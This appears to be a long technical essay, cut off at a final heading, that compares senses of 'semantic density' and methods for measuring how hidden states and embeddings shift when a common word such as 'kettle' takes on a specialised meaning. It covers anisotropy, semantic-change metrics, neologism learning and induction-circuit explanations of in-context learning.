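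A word's density depends on the choice of context vectors. One option is to add up the vectors for the surrounding words, leaving out the word itself. With a current language model, it is more natural to use the word's hidden state at some layer, but the resulting density is hard to interpret without knowing which layer. Before the first layer, every occurrence of a word has the same token embedding (leaving out position vectors), so the density is exactly 1 even for a word with twenty senses. In the top layers, a hidden state often has more to do with the next token, so the density of "kettle" may partly reflect how varied the words after it are.

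Thirty uses of a word in one memo are also less informative than thirty uses in thirty memos. In a 500-token memo, the uses are about 17 tokens apart. If each context is the 15 tokens on either side of the word, neighbouring contexts share nearly half their tokens, which raises the density regardless of what the word means.

Frequency matters because a common word tends to turn up in many kinds of text. Two random contexts of "thing" will usually have less in common than two random contexts of "kettle", even though "thing" hasn't taken on a specialised meaning. This is because the texts are more varied. Having more occurrences makes the average similarity between contexts steadier but doesn't by itself raise or lower it. To show that "kettle" had an unusual density, a researcher would need to compare it with words of similar frequency from similar texts.

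Words with several senses raise a different difficulty, because their contexts tend to form clusters. Suppose a word has two senses, that two uses in the same sense have an average cosine similarity of $a$, and that two uses in different senses have an average of $b$. If a share $p$ of the uses have the specialised sense and there are many uses, the density is approximately

$$D \approx \left(p^2 + (1-p)^2\right)a + 2p(1-p)\,b$$

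With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, the results are as follows.

| Share of uses in the specialised sense | Density |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.50 |

A specialised sense that accounts for one use in a hundred hardly affects the density, even though its contexts are very different from the rest. A density of 0.5 could come either from two tight clusters of equal size or from a single vague sense in which every pair of uses has a similarity of about 0.5. Telling these apart requires looking at the individual vectors.

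### Hidden states in a narrow cone

All these figures treat a cosine similarity of 0 as the sign of two unrelated uses. For hidden states, that is often wrong. The hidden states of completely unrelated words can point in roughly the same direction, as if they all lay inside a narrow cone. This is called anisotropy. Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing*, measure it with an approximation from earlier work, which amounts to the average cosine similarity between the vectors $v$ of two randomly chosen tokens:

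$$A = \mathbb{E}_{i \neq j}\left[\cos(v(w_i), v(w_j))\right]$$

Adding $(12, 12)$ to each vector in the earlier mixed set of contexts, $(4, 3)$, $(5, 0)$ and $(0, 5)$, shows how this inflates density. The vectors become $(16, 15)$, $(17, 12)$ and $(12, 17)$. The differences between them stay the same, but their density rises from 0.47 to 0.97. Someone who saw only the second figure might conclude that "kettle" had the same meaning in all three texts.

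*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured this effect in BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo. The average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words differed from zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which builds a fixed vector for each word from its letters. Anisotropy generally increased in higher layers, although BERT's second-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last. In GPT-2's last layer, the average similarity was close to 1, so a density of 0.97 for "kettle" there would be unremarkable.

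One remedy is to subtract the baseline $A$ from the density. This helps, but if the baseline is 0.95, no word can exceed it by more than 0.05, so real differences fall within a small range. Another is to subtract an average vector, $(12, 12)$ in the example, from every hidden state before calculating any cosines. The average has to come from many different words, because an average over the uses of "kettle" alone would also remove what those uses have in common, which is what density is supposed to measure.

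These corrections can also remove meaning. Kozlowski and colleagues tried one called whitening, which rescales the space so that the vectors spread evenly and no direction is correlated with another. Whitening Gemma-3's token embeddings reduced their average correlation with human ratings of the words by about 20%. People's ratings are correlated across different scales (they tend to rate soft things as kind, for instance), and the researchers think whitening discards that shared structure. This result applies to the stored embedding table, and hidden states may behave differently.

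Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe earlier findings that training pushes rare tokens in much the same direction, so that they cluster together whatever they mean. Two rare words could therefore look like close neighbours mainly because both are rare. In their own experiment, the researchers trained an eight-layer model on about 10 million tokens and changed the training procedure so that each update also affected tokens with similar grammatical roles. This reduced both anisotropy and the model's tendency to prefer sentences with more frequent words, and the two were correlated. The experiment is evidence that the two can be linked, but the model was tiny by current standards, so it is weaker evidence that they are linked in a 2026 chatbot.

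Researchers also disagree about what causes anisotropy and whether it is harmful. Some attribute it to training on word prediction, others to how the query and key matrices in attention develop during training. Some studies found that reducing anisotropy improved sentence comparison, while others found that more anisotropic vectors could be better for grouping texts by meaning. For measuring the density of "kettle", the baseline matters more than the cause. The 2019 figures shouldn't be applied to a current model, and even within one model, the baseline for one layer may be wrong for the next.

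### Neighbours in meaning

Psychologists who study reading use a similar phrase, semantic neighbourhood density, for how many words are close to a given word in meaning, or how close the nearest ones are. They can find a word's neighbours by asking people to list the features of things and counting the shared ones, by asking for the first word that comes to mind, or by looking for words that occur in similar contexts. These methods can give quite different lists. Shared features might put "sheep" near "goat" and "cow", while similar contexts might put it near "bleating" and "herd".

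*Model interpretability enhances domain generalization in the case of textual complexity modeling* uses semantic density to help predict how hard a text is to read. It notes that a dense set of distant neighbours makes a word easier to recognise, while a dense set of near ones can make it harder. The paper counts a word's neighbours in a lexicon that links groups of synonyms. It starts with every group that contains the word, follows up to five links outwards, and takes the logarithm of the number of groups reached. A word with many senses belongs to many groups, so it starts with more neighbours than a word with one sense.

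The memo doesn't change this measure for "kettle", because it doesn't add links to the lexicon. The memo might still be easier to follow for some words than for others, and neighbourhood density could be one reason. Having many near neighbours, such as "pot" and "teapot" for "kettle", might make a word's meaning harder for context to override, or it might make it easier to slip from one meaning to another. We can't infer which is true of a language model from effects on human word recognition.

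### Meaning packed into a term

In the sociology of education, *Making semantic waves* (Maton, 2013) defines semantic density as the degree to which meaning is condensed in a term, symbol or gesture. Maton's example is "gold", which has a higher semantic density in chemistry than in everyday use. In everyday use, the word means a shiny yellow metal that people make into jewellery and coins. In chemistry, it also brings in an atomic number, an electron configuration, a lattice structure and much else, each connected to further ideas such as the periodic table.

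Maton and Doran (2017), in *Semantic density*, explain the idea with an invented word. "There is a Gwiffly" gives the word a single isolated meaning. Adding that there are two kinds, A and B, and then that A is red and B is blue, relates "Gwiffly" to more meanings and so increases its density. Density does not depend on a word's length. They contrast "lipopolysaccharide", whose parts each have a technical meaning in biology, with "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious", which only looks as though it has many meaningful parts.

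Density in this sense depends on who is using the word and where. Maton suggests that "cilia" probably has a higher density in biology research than in school textbooks, and perhaps a higher density in textbooks than in classroom talk. Density can also change within a lesson. In one lesson he analyses, the class first describes cilia as "little hairs", which leaves out most of the term's meaning. The teacher then begins to connect the word to pathogens and the body's defences. *The Use of Different Translation Devices to Analyze Knowledge-Building*, a study of a university chemistry class, uses networks of connected concepts to trace how everyday words sometimes take on technical meanings.

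This is probably the closest of the four uses to what people mean when they say a memo packs a new meaning into a word. Such a memo both adds to the word's density and changes its sense, but either can happen without much of the other. Chemistry adds a lot to the meaning of "gold", though the word still refers to the same metal. The finance department changes what "kettle" refers to, and could do so with a one-line definition that has very few connections to anything else. An experiment on the effects of density would need to vary the two separately, for example by comparing a one-line redefinition of "kettle" with a long technical account of ordinary kettles.

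### Confidence in an answer

Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, mean something else entirely. Their semantic density is a confidence score for one answer $y_*$ to a prompt $x$. They get the model to produce several different answers $y_i$, and a smaller model estimates how likely each is to contradict $y_*$ (probability $p_c$) or to be unrelated to it ($p_n$). Agreement counts as 1, irrelevance as a half and contradiction as 0, and the score is an average weighted by how probable each answer was:

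$$SD(y_* \mid x) = \frac{\sum_i p(y_i \mid x)\, K_i}{\sum_i p(y_i \mid x)}, \qquad K_i = 1 - p_c(y_*, y_i \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, p_n(y_*, y_i \mid x)$$

For example, if answers that clearly agree with $y_*$ carry 60% of the weight, unrelated ones 10% and contradictory ones 30%, the score is 0.65. (In practice they also adjust the probabilities for the length of each answer.)

They tested the score on seven open models and four sets of questions. It separated correct answers from incorrect ones better than six other methods in 26 of the 28 combinations. With Mixtral 8x22B on a set of conversational questions, a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 79% of the time, compared with 61% for an earlier method called semantic entropy.

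A high semantic density wouldn't show that a model had understood "kettle". If the model consistently took the word to mean a container for boiling water, its answers would agree with one another, and a wrong answer could score close to 1.

### Four claims about moving embeddings

"Semantic density moves embeddings" could therefore mean many things. For a common word that a text uses in a specialised sense, it helps to replace the slogan with four claims:

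1. The stored vector for the word changes.
2. The word's average hidden state changes.
3. Its hidden states land where training put little.
4. The model behaves differently.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because most of them can be true while the others are false.

The stored vector is the easiest to check. Only further training can change it, so a developer could compare the row for "kettle" before and after training on such memos.

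To show that the average hidden state changes, a researcher would need many ordinary texts and many specialised ones, with hidden states taken from the same layer. The researcher would also need to check how far words that keep their usual meaning, such as "customer", move between the same texts, to allow for ordinary variation. A change in density wouldn't be enough to show that the average had changed, because the contexts can spread out evenly around an average that keeps its direction. The average can also move while the density stays the same, as the rotated vectors showed.

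When a common word takes on a specialised meaning, its hidden states may land in a region that is sparse in the training data or in a crowded one. If the hidden states for "kettle" move towards those for "contract", they may be entering one of the most crowded parts of the space. Testing this requires a large reference collection of hidden states from text like the training data. The comparison should use individual hidden states because an average can be misleading. If half the uses of "kettle" are in a kitchen cluster and half are in a finance cluster, their average falls between the two, which could be an empty region even if every single use is somewhere familiar.

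Testing behaviour means asking the model questions whose answers differ between the two senses. A hidden state can change in a direction that has little effect on later layers, and then the answers stay the same. The model can also answer correctly without much change in the hidden state of "kettle", because it can use the hidden states of "contract", "customer" and "renews" instead. If the answers change, some hidden states must have changed, since the memo can affect the output only through them. Finding out whether those of "kettle" were responsible would take an experiment that alters them directly.

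## How far a specialised sense lies from the everyday one

Linguists who study how words change over the centuries have methods for measuring the distance between two uses of a word, and the same methods work for "kettle". They take sentences containing the word from two bodies of text (corpora), run them through a language model, and keep the word's hidden state from each sentence. If the tokenizer splits the word into pieces, they can average the vectors for the pieces, as *Do Not Fire the Linguist* (2022) does. This gives two sets of vectors, $A$ and $B$, one for each corpus.

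The two corpora can differ in subject instead of period. *A Wind of Change* (Schlechtweg, Hätty and colleagues, 2019) also compares general German with the German of cookery. For example, "Form" usually means a shape, but in recipes it mostly means a baking tin.

### Comparing averages or comparing pairs

Prototype distance (PRT) compares the average vector of each set:

$$\text{PRT}(A, B) = 1 - \cos(\mu_A, \mu_B), \qquad \mu_A = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} a$$

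Average pairwise distance (APD), which *Analysing Lexical Semantic Change with Contextualised Word Representations* (2020) proposed for hidden states, pairs every use in one corpus with every use in the other:

$$\text{APD}(A, B) = \frac{1}{|A||B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B}\left(1 - \cos(a, b)\right)$$

The two can disagree when a word keeps its old sense beside the new one. Suppose that every kitchen use of "kettle" has the hidden state $(1, 0)$ and every finance use has $(0, 1)$. (Real distances would be smaller because of anisotropy.)

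| "Kettle" in general text | "Kettle" in company text | PRT | APD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kitchen | All finance | 1 | 1 |
| All kitchen | Half kitchen, half finance | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| All kitchen | 90% kitchen, 10% finance | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| Half kitchen, half finance | Half kitchen, half finance | 0 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the company average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $(1, 0)$. Half of the cross pairs match two kitchen uses, at distance 0, and half match a kitchen use with a finance use, at distance 1, so APD is 0.50. In the third row, the few finance uses barely change the direction of the average, so they have little effect on PRT. APD reflects them better, but it is also 0.50 in the last row, where the two corpora use the word in exactly the same way.

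A little algebra explains this. If we scale all the vectors to length 1 and call the two averages $\bar{u}_A$ and $\bar{u}_B$, then

$$\text{APD} = 1 - \lVert \bar{u}_A \rVert \, \lVert \bar{u}_B \rVert \, (1 - \text{PRT})$$

The lengths of the averages depend on how similar the word's uses are within each corpus, which Sagi and colleagues call semantic density. APD therefore reflects both how far the word's meaning moves between the corpora and how much its uses vary within each one. *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change* (2024) describes PRT as capturing a shift in a word's dominant meaning and APD as capturing a shift in its degree of polysemy (how many senses it has). The description of APD isn't quite right, because a word that is equally ambiguous in both corpora gets a high APD even though its degree of polysemy hasn't changed.

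Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, propose looking for each use's closest match in the other corpus instead:

$$\text{AMD}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \min_{b \in B}\left(1 - \cos(a, b)\right)$$

The measure then averages the two directions. In the second row of the table, every general use has a perfect match in the company text, so that direction gives 0. Half of the company uses have no good match in the general text, so the other direction gives 0.5. We can tell from this difference which corpus has the extra sense. In the last row both directions give 0, as they should. But a single stray finance use in the general corpus could match every finance use in the memos and hide the change. A second version of the measure (SAMD) prevents this by using each vector only once.

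### A test on the language of cooking

The closest existing test to the kettle question is a German dataset from *SURel* (Hätty, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde, 2019). *SURel* is about sub-technical terms, words that belong to both everyday and specialist language. These are apparently common, as the paper cites an earlier finding that they make up half of legal terminology. Some have a narrower meaning in the specialist field, and others have a completely different one, like "bug" in computer science. "Kettle" in the finance memo would be the second kind.

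In one study, researchers chose 22 words whose meanings they expected to shift by different amounts between a general web corpus of about 126 million words and a cooking corpus of about 1.3 million. For each word, they drew 20 pairs of sentences from the general corpus, 20 from the cooking corpus, and 20 with one sentence from each. Four native speakers rated how related the word's meanings were in each of the 1,320 pairs, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). The raters agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.88.

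"Schnee" and "Strudel" differed most from their everyday meanings. "Schnee" ordinarily means snow, as in a sentence Schlechtweg and colleagues quote about clearing it from railway tracks, but cooks use it for beaten egg whites. Its average rating across the two corpora was 1.05, close to the minimum. "Schnittlauch" (chives) got 4.00. "Messer" (knife) got 3.5 because the cooking texts used only some of its ordinary meanings.

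Hätty and colleagues then checked whether a model could reproduce the human ranking. They trained word2vec, a small network that learns one vector per word by predicting nearby words, on each corpus separately. Separately trained networks have different coordinate systems, so the researchers rotated one space to fit the other as closely as possible and measured the cosine similarity between each word's two vectors. The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.866 with the human one, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. The nearest neighbours of "Schnee" changed from words such as "mud" and "foggy" to "egg whites" and "foamy".

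Schlechtweg and colleagues tried many more methods on 21 of the words and got a best score of 0.851 with the same kind of model. They also ran a control that makes these scores much less impressive. For each word, they pooled the sentences from both corpora, shuffled them, and split them again in roughly the original numbers. Both corpora now contained a similar mix of everyday and cooking senses, so a method that measured sense change should have lost most of its ability to rank the words. The correlation fell from 0.816 to 0.180 on a comparable dataset of historical German, but only from 0.767 to 0.763 on the cooking words.

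Frequency may be part of the reason, since the words that shifted most also tended to be rarer in the cooking corpus. But when the researchers cut every word to about 50 uses per corpus, the correlation after shuffling was still 0.576. They suggest that shuffling mixes two sets of uses, each with one sense, into two ambiguous sets, and that the models may count this variety as change, much as APD does in the last row of the table. So a correlation of 0.85 across 21 words doesn't show that the distances measure sense alone, though the new neighbours of "Schnee" are still good evidence that its vector reflected the cooking sense.

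Hätty and colleagues had the same problem when they extended their method to 1,125 words. They found large shifts for "komplett" (complete) and "anderes" (different), which have no special meaning in cooking but occur in many contexts. "Artikel" (article) also had a large shift, because the cooking sites repeated a sentence saying that Wikipedia had an article on the topic. They corrected for this by recalculating each word's shift after shuffling and subtracting the result from the original. This removed many false positives, but it also demoted real cooking terms such as "schlagen" (to beat or whip), probably because their ordinary uses are varied too.

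### Scores since 2025

Goworek and Dubossarsky tested the measures on hidden states, using benchmarks in seven languages with 31 to 100 words each. Most of the benchmarks compare texts from different periods, so they match the kettle memo less directly than the cooking words do. The scores are again Spearman correlations with human ratings.

| Source of the hidden states | APD | PRT | Best result |
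|---|---|---|---|
| XL-LEXEME | 0.635 | 0.643 | 0.694 |
| General multilingual models | about 0.35 | about 0.35 | 0.526 |

XL-LEXEME is a model trained specifically to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. SAMD gave both of the best results, after the researchers reduced the hidden states to the few directions in which each word's uses varied most.

The difference between the rows matters more here than the choice of measure. Without special training, a model's hidden states vary with topic, grammar and style as well as meaning, and the distances between them only loosely match human judgments of meaning. These models all read the text on both sides of a word, as BERT does, so the figures may not apply to a chatbot.

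Benchmarks probably also overstate how well the measures work, because people choose the test words in advance. Goworek and Dubossarsky cite a 2025 study by Umarova, Lee and Kim, who applied such methods to whole vocabularies and found that many high-scoring words reflected differences of topic or domain. Someone who compared the finance department's memos with web text in this way would probably find "kettle" on a long list with "customer" and "quarter".

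All these measures describe a word across a corpus, and recognising the sense of one particular use is a separate problem. Aloraini, Nenadic and colleagues (2026), in *The SlangTrack Dataset*, tested this with words that have both slang and ordinary senses, such as "salty", which can mean resentful. Their best system was a fine-tuned version of BERT with added information about sentiment and emotion. It scored 92% on ordinary uses but only 72% on slang ones. (The score, F1, is high only if the system finds most of the uses in a category and rarely puts others there by mistake.)

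### Why a large distance does not make a text unfamiliar

Sense change is measured between two corpora, and a model may have trained on both. "Schnee" was rated near the top of the scale for sense change, but weather reports and meringue recipes that use the word are both common on the German web. Neither use is likely to be out-of-distribution for a current model that reads German. A text can also be unlike anything in the training data while using every word in its usual sense.

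Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues (2021), in *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change*, prefer the term "usage change" to "meaning change" because a word may have the same senses in two corpora and differ only in which one dominates. They trained separate word vectors on tweets by younger and older celebrities and compared each word's 1,000 nearest neighbours in the two spaces. The neighbours of "assist" included "points" and "shutout" for the younger group and "coordinate" and "locate" for the older group, though presumably both groups know both the sporting and the everyday meaning.

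They also criticise the rotation that Hätty and colleagues used. It tries to match every word's position in one corpus to its position in the other, including the words that have changed, so it can hide some real changes and push stable words apart. Comparing lists of neighbours avoids the rotation, but it still only compares two corpora with each other.

To get closer to measuring how unfamiliar the text is, a researcher would have to use a sample of the model's training data as one of the corpora, then measure the distance from each "kettle" in the memo to the nearest "kettle" in the sample. But a sample can miss rare senses. If the finance sense accounted for one in 10,000 uses of "kettle" in the training data, a random sample of 1,000 uses would miss it about 90% of the time. Also, a use far from every "kettle" in the training data could still lie in the crowded region around "contract".

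### Further training on specialist text

Further training on the finance memos could also move the token embedding for "kettle", but the size of that movement may not be a good measure of how much the word's meaning had changed.

In one of the methods they tested, Schlechtweg and colleagues trained word2vec on one corpus, used the resulting vectors as the starting point for training on the other, and measured how far each word's vector moved. They expected a word used in similar contexts in both corpora to need only a small update. The method hardly worked. Its average correlation with the human rankings was 0.082 for the cooking words and −0.017 for the historical ones, and training for longer didn't help. They suspect that word frequency outweighed everything else, because a word that occurs more often in the second corpus gets more updates.

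The vector for a word that appears thirty times in every memo might therefore move a lot, whatever the word means there. Word2vec also stores almost everything it learns in word vectors, whereas a large language model has billions of other weights. The language model might learn the finance sense of "kettle" mostly in its later layers and leave the token embedding nearly unchanged. When all the weights change together, it is hard to tell what the change in one embedding contributed.

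### Training one new word in a frozen model

Neologism learning removes this difficulty by training a single row of the embedding matrix and freezing everything else. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) introduced the method, and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested it in detail in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, using Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google. They added a new token $c$ to the vocabulary and started its embedding as a copy of an unrelated word's, such as "accurate" or "single". Each training example had a request of the form "Give me a $c$ answer", a response with the quality $c$ was meant to stand for, such as being very short, and a second response showing what the model would normally have written.

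Training makes the wanted response more probable, both in itself and relative to the usual one. Each step changes only the new row, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss:

$$E[c] \leftarrow E[c] - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial E[c]}$$

Because nothing else changes, any difference in behaviour must come from that vector and the hidden states computed from it. The model's output is the same as before on any prompt that doesn't contain the new word.

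For each of seven qualities, Hewitt and colleagues used 2,100 training examples based on 700 questions, then tested the word on 100 other questions. They report how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples the word closed. For one-sentence answers, for instance, the model's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples averaged 1.2. The word closed 98% of that gap, which works out at about two sentences per answer. A figure above 100% means that the model went further than its examples.

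| What the new word stood for | New word | Model's description of it | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The last two columns come from asking the model what the word meant. It had never seen a definition, but it could often give a usable one. The word for wrong answers, for example, was described as meaning responses with "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". The researchers checked these descriptions by putting them into the request in place of the new word and measuring the effect again. However, a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote the long descriptions by summarising Gemma's replies to a questionnaire, so they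 may sometimes reflect how Gemma was writing as well as what it wrote about the word.

Some of the synonyms made little sense to a human reader. In an early experiment, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word it had learned from one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median length from 37 sentences to 4. According to the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, explicitly asking Gemma for a single sentence didn't produce the same terse tone.

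Other synonyms look like remnants of the starting word. The word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and the model's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of these had much effect on how often the model used "like", though the trained word worked almost perfectly. The word for short answers began as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". Hewitt and colleagues don't test this explanation, but if it is right, a stored vector can acquire a new function while keeping much of its old meaning. A model with a retrained "kettle" might then use the word correctly in finance memos but still name a kitchen appliance when asked for a synonym.

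The trained vectors also tended to become unusually long compared with ordinary word vectors. Adding a penalty that kept their length near 1 generally improved results somewhat when the researchers trained with more varied requests. But the long vectors also worked, and their effects were specific, whereas mwatkins got vague definitions from GPT-J with made-up vectors. The comparison is loose because the models and questions were different, but it suggests that an unusual position in the embedding space doesn't by itself make a vector meaningless to the model.

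Putting ten examples in the prompt was much less effective for Gemma than training the embedding, but it worked quite well for the stronger Gemini-2.5-Pro. A separate test compared three words trained together with prompts containing five examples. The prompts were better at producing short answers, succeeding 92% of the time against 74%, while the trained word was better for a quality that is hard to put into words: answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer (67% against 28%).

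These words stood for ways of answering and occurred in one kind of request, whereas "kettle" in the memo is a noun for a kind of contract, with customers, deadlines and debts. Hewitt and colleagues also trained new tokens rather than altering existing ones, and they didn't let the model write the new words. A closer test would copy the row for "kettle" into a new token, replace "kettle" with that token throughout the finance memos, and train only the copy. The original row would still be available for questions about tea, and comparing it with the trained copy would show how far the vector had to move to represent the new sense.

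## What repeated use in a new role does to a word's hidden states

A prompt can't change the stored vector for "kettle", so if thirty uses in a memo change anything inside the model, they must change hidden states. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea directly. Its motivating example is much like the memo. A company launches a product called "strawberry", and ideally a model that has read the announcement would stop representing the word as a fruit. The experiment itself gives common words a new role in a pattern unrelated to their meanings, without using any sentences, and checks whether the pattern appears in the hidden states.

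### Sixteen words on a grid

The main version places sixteen words at random on a 4×4 grid: "apple", "bird", "car", "egg", "house", "milk", "plane", "opera", "box", "sand", "sun", "mango", "rock", "math", "code" and "phone". Two words are neighbours if they are next to each other in a row or column. A random walk starts at one word and moves to a randomly chosen neighbour at each step. The model's input is the sequence of visited words, such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", without the grid. The sequence can be up to 1,400 tokens long.

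Its accuracy at each step is the total probability it gives to the words that could legally come next:

$$\text{acc}_t = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{N}(w_t)} p(w \mid w_{1:t})$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(w_t)$ is the set of neighbours of the current word $w_t$.

Park and colleagues mostly used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. At a given layer, they averaged each word's hidden states over its occurrences in the latest 50 tokens. A word might not occur in a stretch that short, so they ran sixteen walks, each starting from a different word. This gave them sixteen average vectors, one per word, for each layer and context length.

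To turn sixteen points in 4,096 dimensions into a picture, they used principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the average of all the points and then finds the direction along which they spread out most:

$$u_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \sum_{w} \left(u \cdot (h_w - \bar{h})\right)^2$$

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the principal components. Plotting the points along the first two gives the flat picture that preserves as much of the spread as possible. Subtracting the average also reduces the effect of anisotropy. The picture can still leave out a lot, and Park and colleagues warn that PCA plots are sometimes misleading.

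With little context, the points for the sixteen words show no trace of the grid. As the walk gets longer, they move into a recognisable 4×4 arrangement at layer 26, with neighbours next to each other. The arrangement is wider in the middle than at the edges. The researchers attribute this to frequency, since a random walk visits each of the four central words about twice as often as each corner. They found similar results in four other models, the largest with 9 billion parameters.

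In another version, the words formed a ring, and the text consisted of randomly chosen pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. "Apple" and "orange" were on opposite sides of the ring. Within a single prompt, their hidden states were still close together at layer 6, as one would expect of two fruits, but almost as far apart as possible around layer 26. The separation was clearer with more context.

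Unlike the sixteen words, the days of the week have an obvious relation to one another, and language models tend to represent them in a circle. Park and colleagues made a new ring by linking days that are not adjacent in the ordinary week, then gave the model pairs of days from it. At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the ordinary week, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions followed the ordinary order at first, soon stopped doing so, and gradually shifted to the new one.

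The weekday test is the closest of these to "kettle", because the old arrangement competes with the new one. The new order came to control the predictions while the old one still accounted for more of the spread, so a researcher who plotted only two components would have concluded that nothing had changed.

### Whether the grid guides the predictions

A picture that looks like a grid is not a measurement, so Park and colleagues also calculated the Dirichlet energy of the sixteen average vectors:

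$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

$A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise, so the energy is low when neighbours have similar hidden states. The energy would also be zero if all sixteen vectors were identical, but the vectors would then be useless for prediction. The researchers rule this out because the plots show distinct points. They also rescaled the vectors so that identical ones could not give a low energy, and got similar but noisier curves.

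The energy fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues conclude that the model first learns the structure of the grid and then uses it to make valid predictions. But the timing alone doesn't establish this, because both changes could have a common cause.

They also considered a simpler explanation, in which the model just remembers what came after each word. If that took only one earlier sighting of the current word, the chance of success after $l$ tokens would be roughly

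$$p_{\text{seen}} = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l$$

where $n$ is the number of words. With sixteen words, this is already 96% after 50 tokens. In practice, accuracy on the 4×4 grid needs about 1,000 tokens to reach 0.90. On larger graphs, Park and colleagues found a slow phase followed by a fast one, which neither this curve nor a version requiring two sightings could match. They took this as evidence that the model was doing something more interesting than copying.

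Finally, they edited the hidden state of the last word in a walk, changing its position along the first two components to match another word's average and leaving the other directions alone. If the model uses these positions, it should then predict the other word's neighbours. On the grid, its top prediction was one of those neighbours 57% of the time, or 68% when the edit covered three components. The figure was 17% without an edit and 16% with a random vector.

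This shows that the first few components affect what the model predicts, but not that the model uses them as a map. If the edit made the later layers process "apple" as "plane", the model would predict the neighbours of "plane" whether it used a map or merely copied whatever had followed "plane" earlier in the walk. Park and colleagues call the test preliminary and the causal link incomplete.

### How an induction circuit solves the task

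Arditi, in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026), argues that copying is enough after all. An induction circuit, described by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), is a pair of attention heads in different layers that together apply the rule "if B came after A before, predict B after A". If the finance memo contains "each kettle lapses" and the model reads "if a kettle" some sentences later, the circuit predicts "lapses" as the next word.

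1. At the first "lapses", a previous-token head gives most of its attention to the token before. It copies information about "kettle" into the hidden state of "lapses".
2. At the later "kettle", an induction head in a higher layer produces a query that matches positions whose previous token was "kettle". It therefore attends to "lapses".
3. The induction head copies information about "lapses" into the hidden state of the later "kettle", which makes "lapses" more probable as the next token.

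The circuit needs two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the hidden states of "lapses" and the later "kettle" initially have nothing in common that would let an attention head match them. The previous-token head supplies the link. In larger models the details are more complicated, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but the principle is the same.

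The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are. Olsson and colleagues note that induction heads can therefore work out of distribution in some sense, as long as the patterns early in a text continue later in it. The heads can use the fact that "opera" often follows "plane" in some of these walks, even though it rarely does in ordinary text.

Consecutive words are always neighbours on the grid, so any word that followed "apple" before is a legal next step now. By combining several earlier occurrences of "apple", the circuit can spread probability over all of the word's neighbours without representing the grid itself.

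To find the heads for this test, Arditi gave Llama-3.1-8B a random sequence of 32 tokens, repeated it, and measured where each of the model's 1,024 heads attended. Previous-token heads attend one place back, while induction heads attend to the token that came after the current token's first occurrence. Arditi then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads of each kind to zero and ran the grid task again.

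Removing the top 4 induction heads lowered accuracy from about 0.90 to about 0.60, and removing the top 32 lowered it to about 0.40. Removing just the top 2 previous-token heads lowered it to below 0.60, and removing the top 32 lowered it to about 0.30. With 32 random heads removed, it was still about 0.85. Without induction heads, accuracy was lower but kept improving as the walk provided more context, whereas without previous-token heads it stopped improving.

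This is strong evidence that the model relies heavily on induction circuits here. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for another artificial task. Removing the induction heads reduced two small models to chance performance. A third model had 3 billion parameters, and its performance fell sharply but stayed above chance. Removing random heads made little difference.

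Arditi goes further in the abstract of the reply, claiming that induction circuits can fully explain performance on the grid. The ablations don't quite support that. Chance on this task is about 19%, so an accuracy of 0.40 that is still rising means something else is helping. It could be weaker induction heads outside the top 32 or a different mechanism.

Switching off the top 32 induction heads more than halved accuracy, but the grid remained in the hidden states, so the grid isn't sufficient for good predictions. Switching off the top 32 previous-token heads broke up the grid, which suggests that these heads help produce it.

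### How mixing neighbours produces a grid

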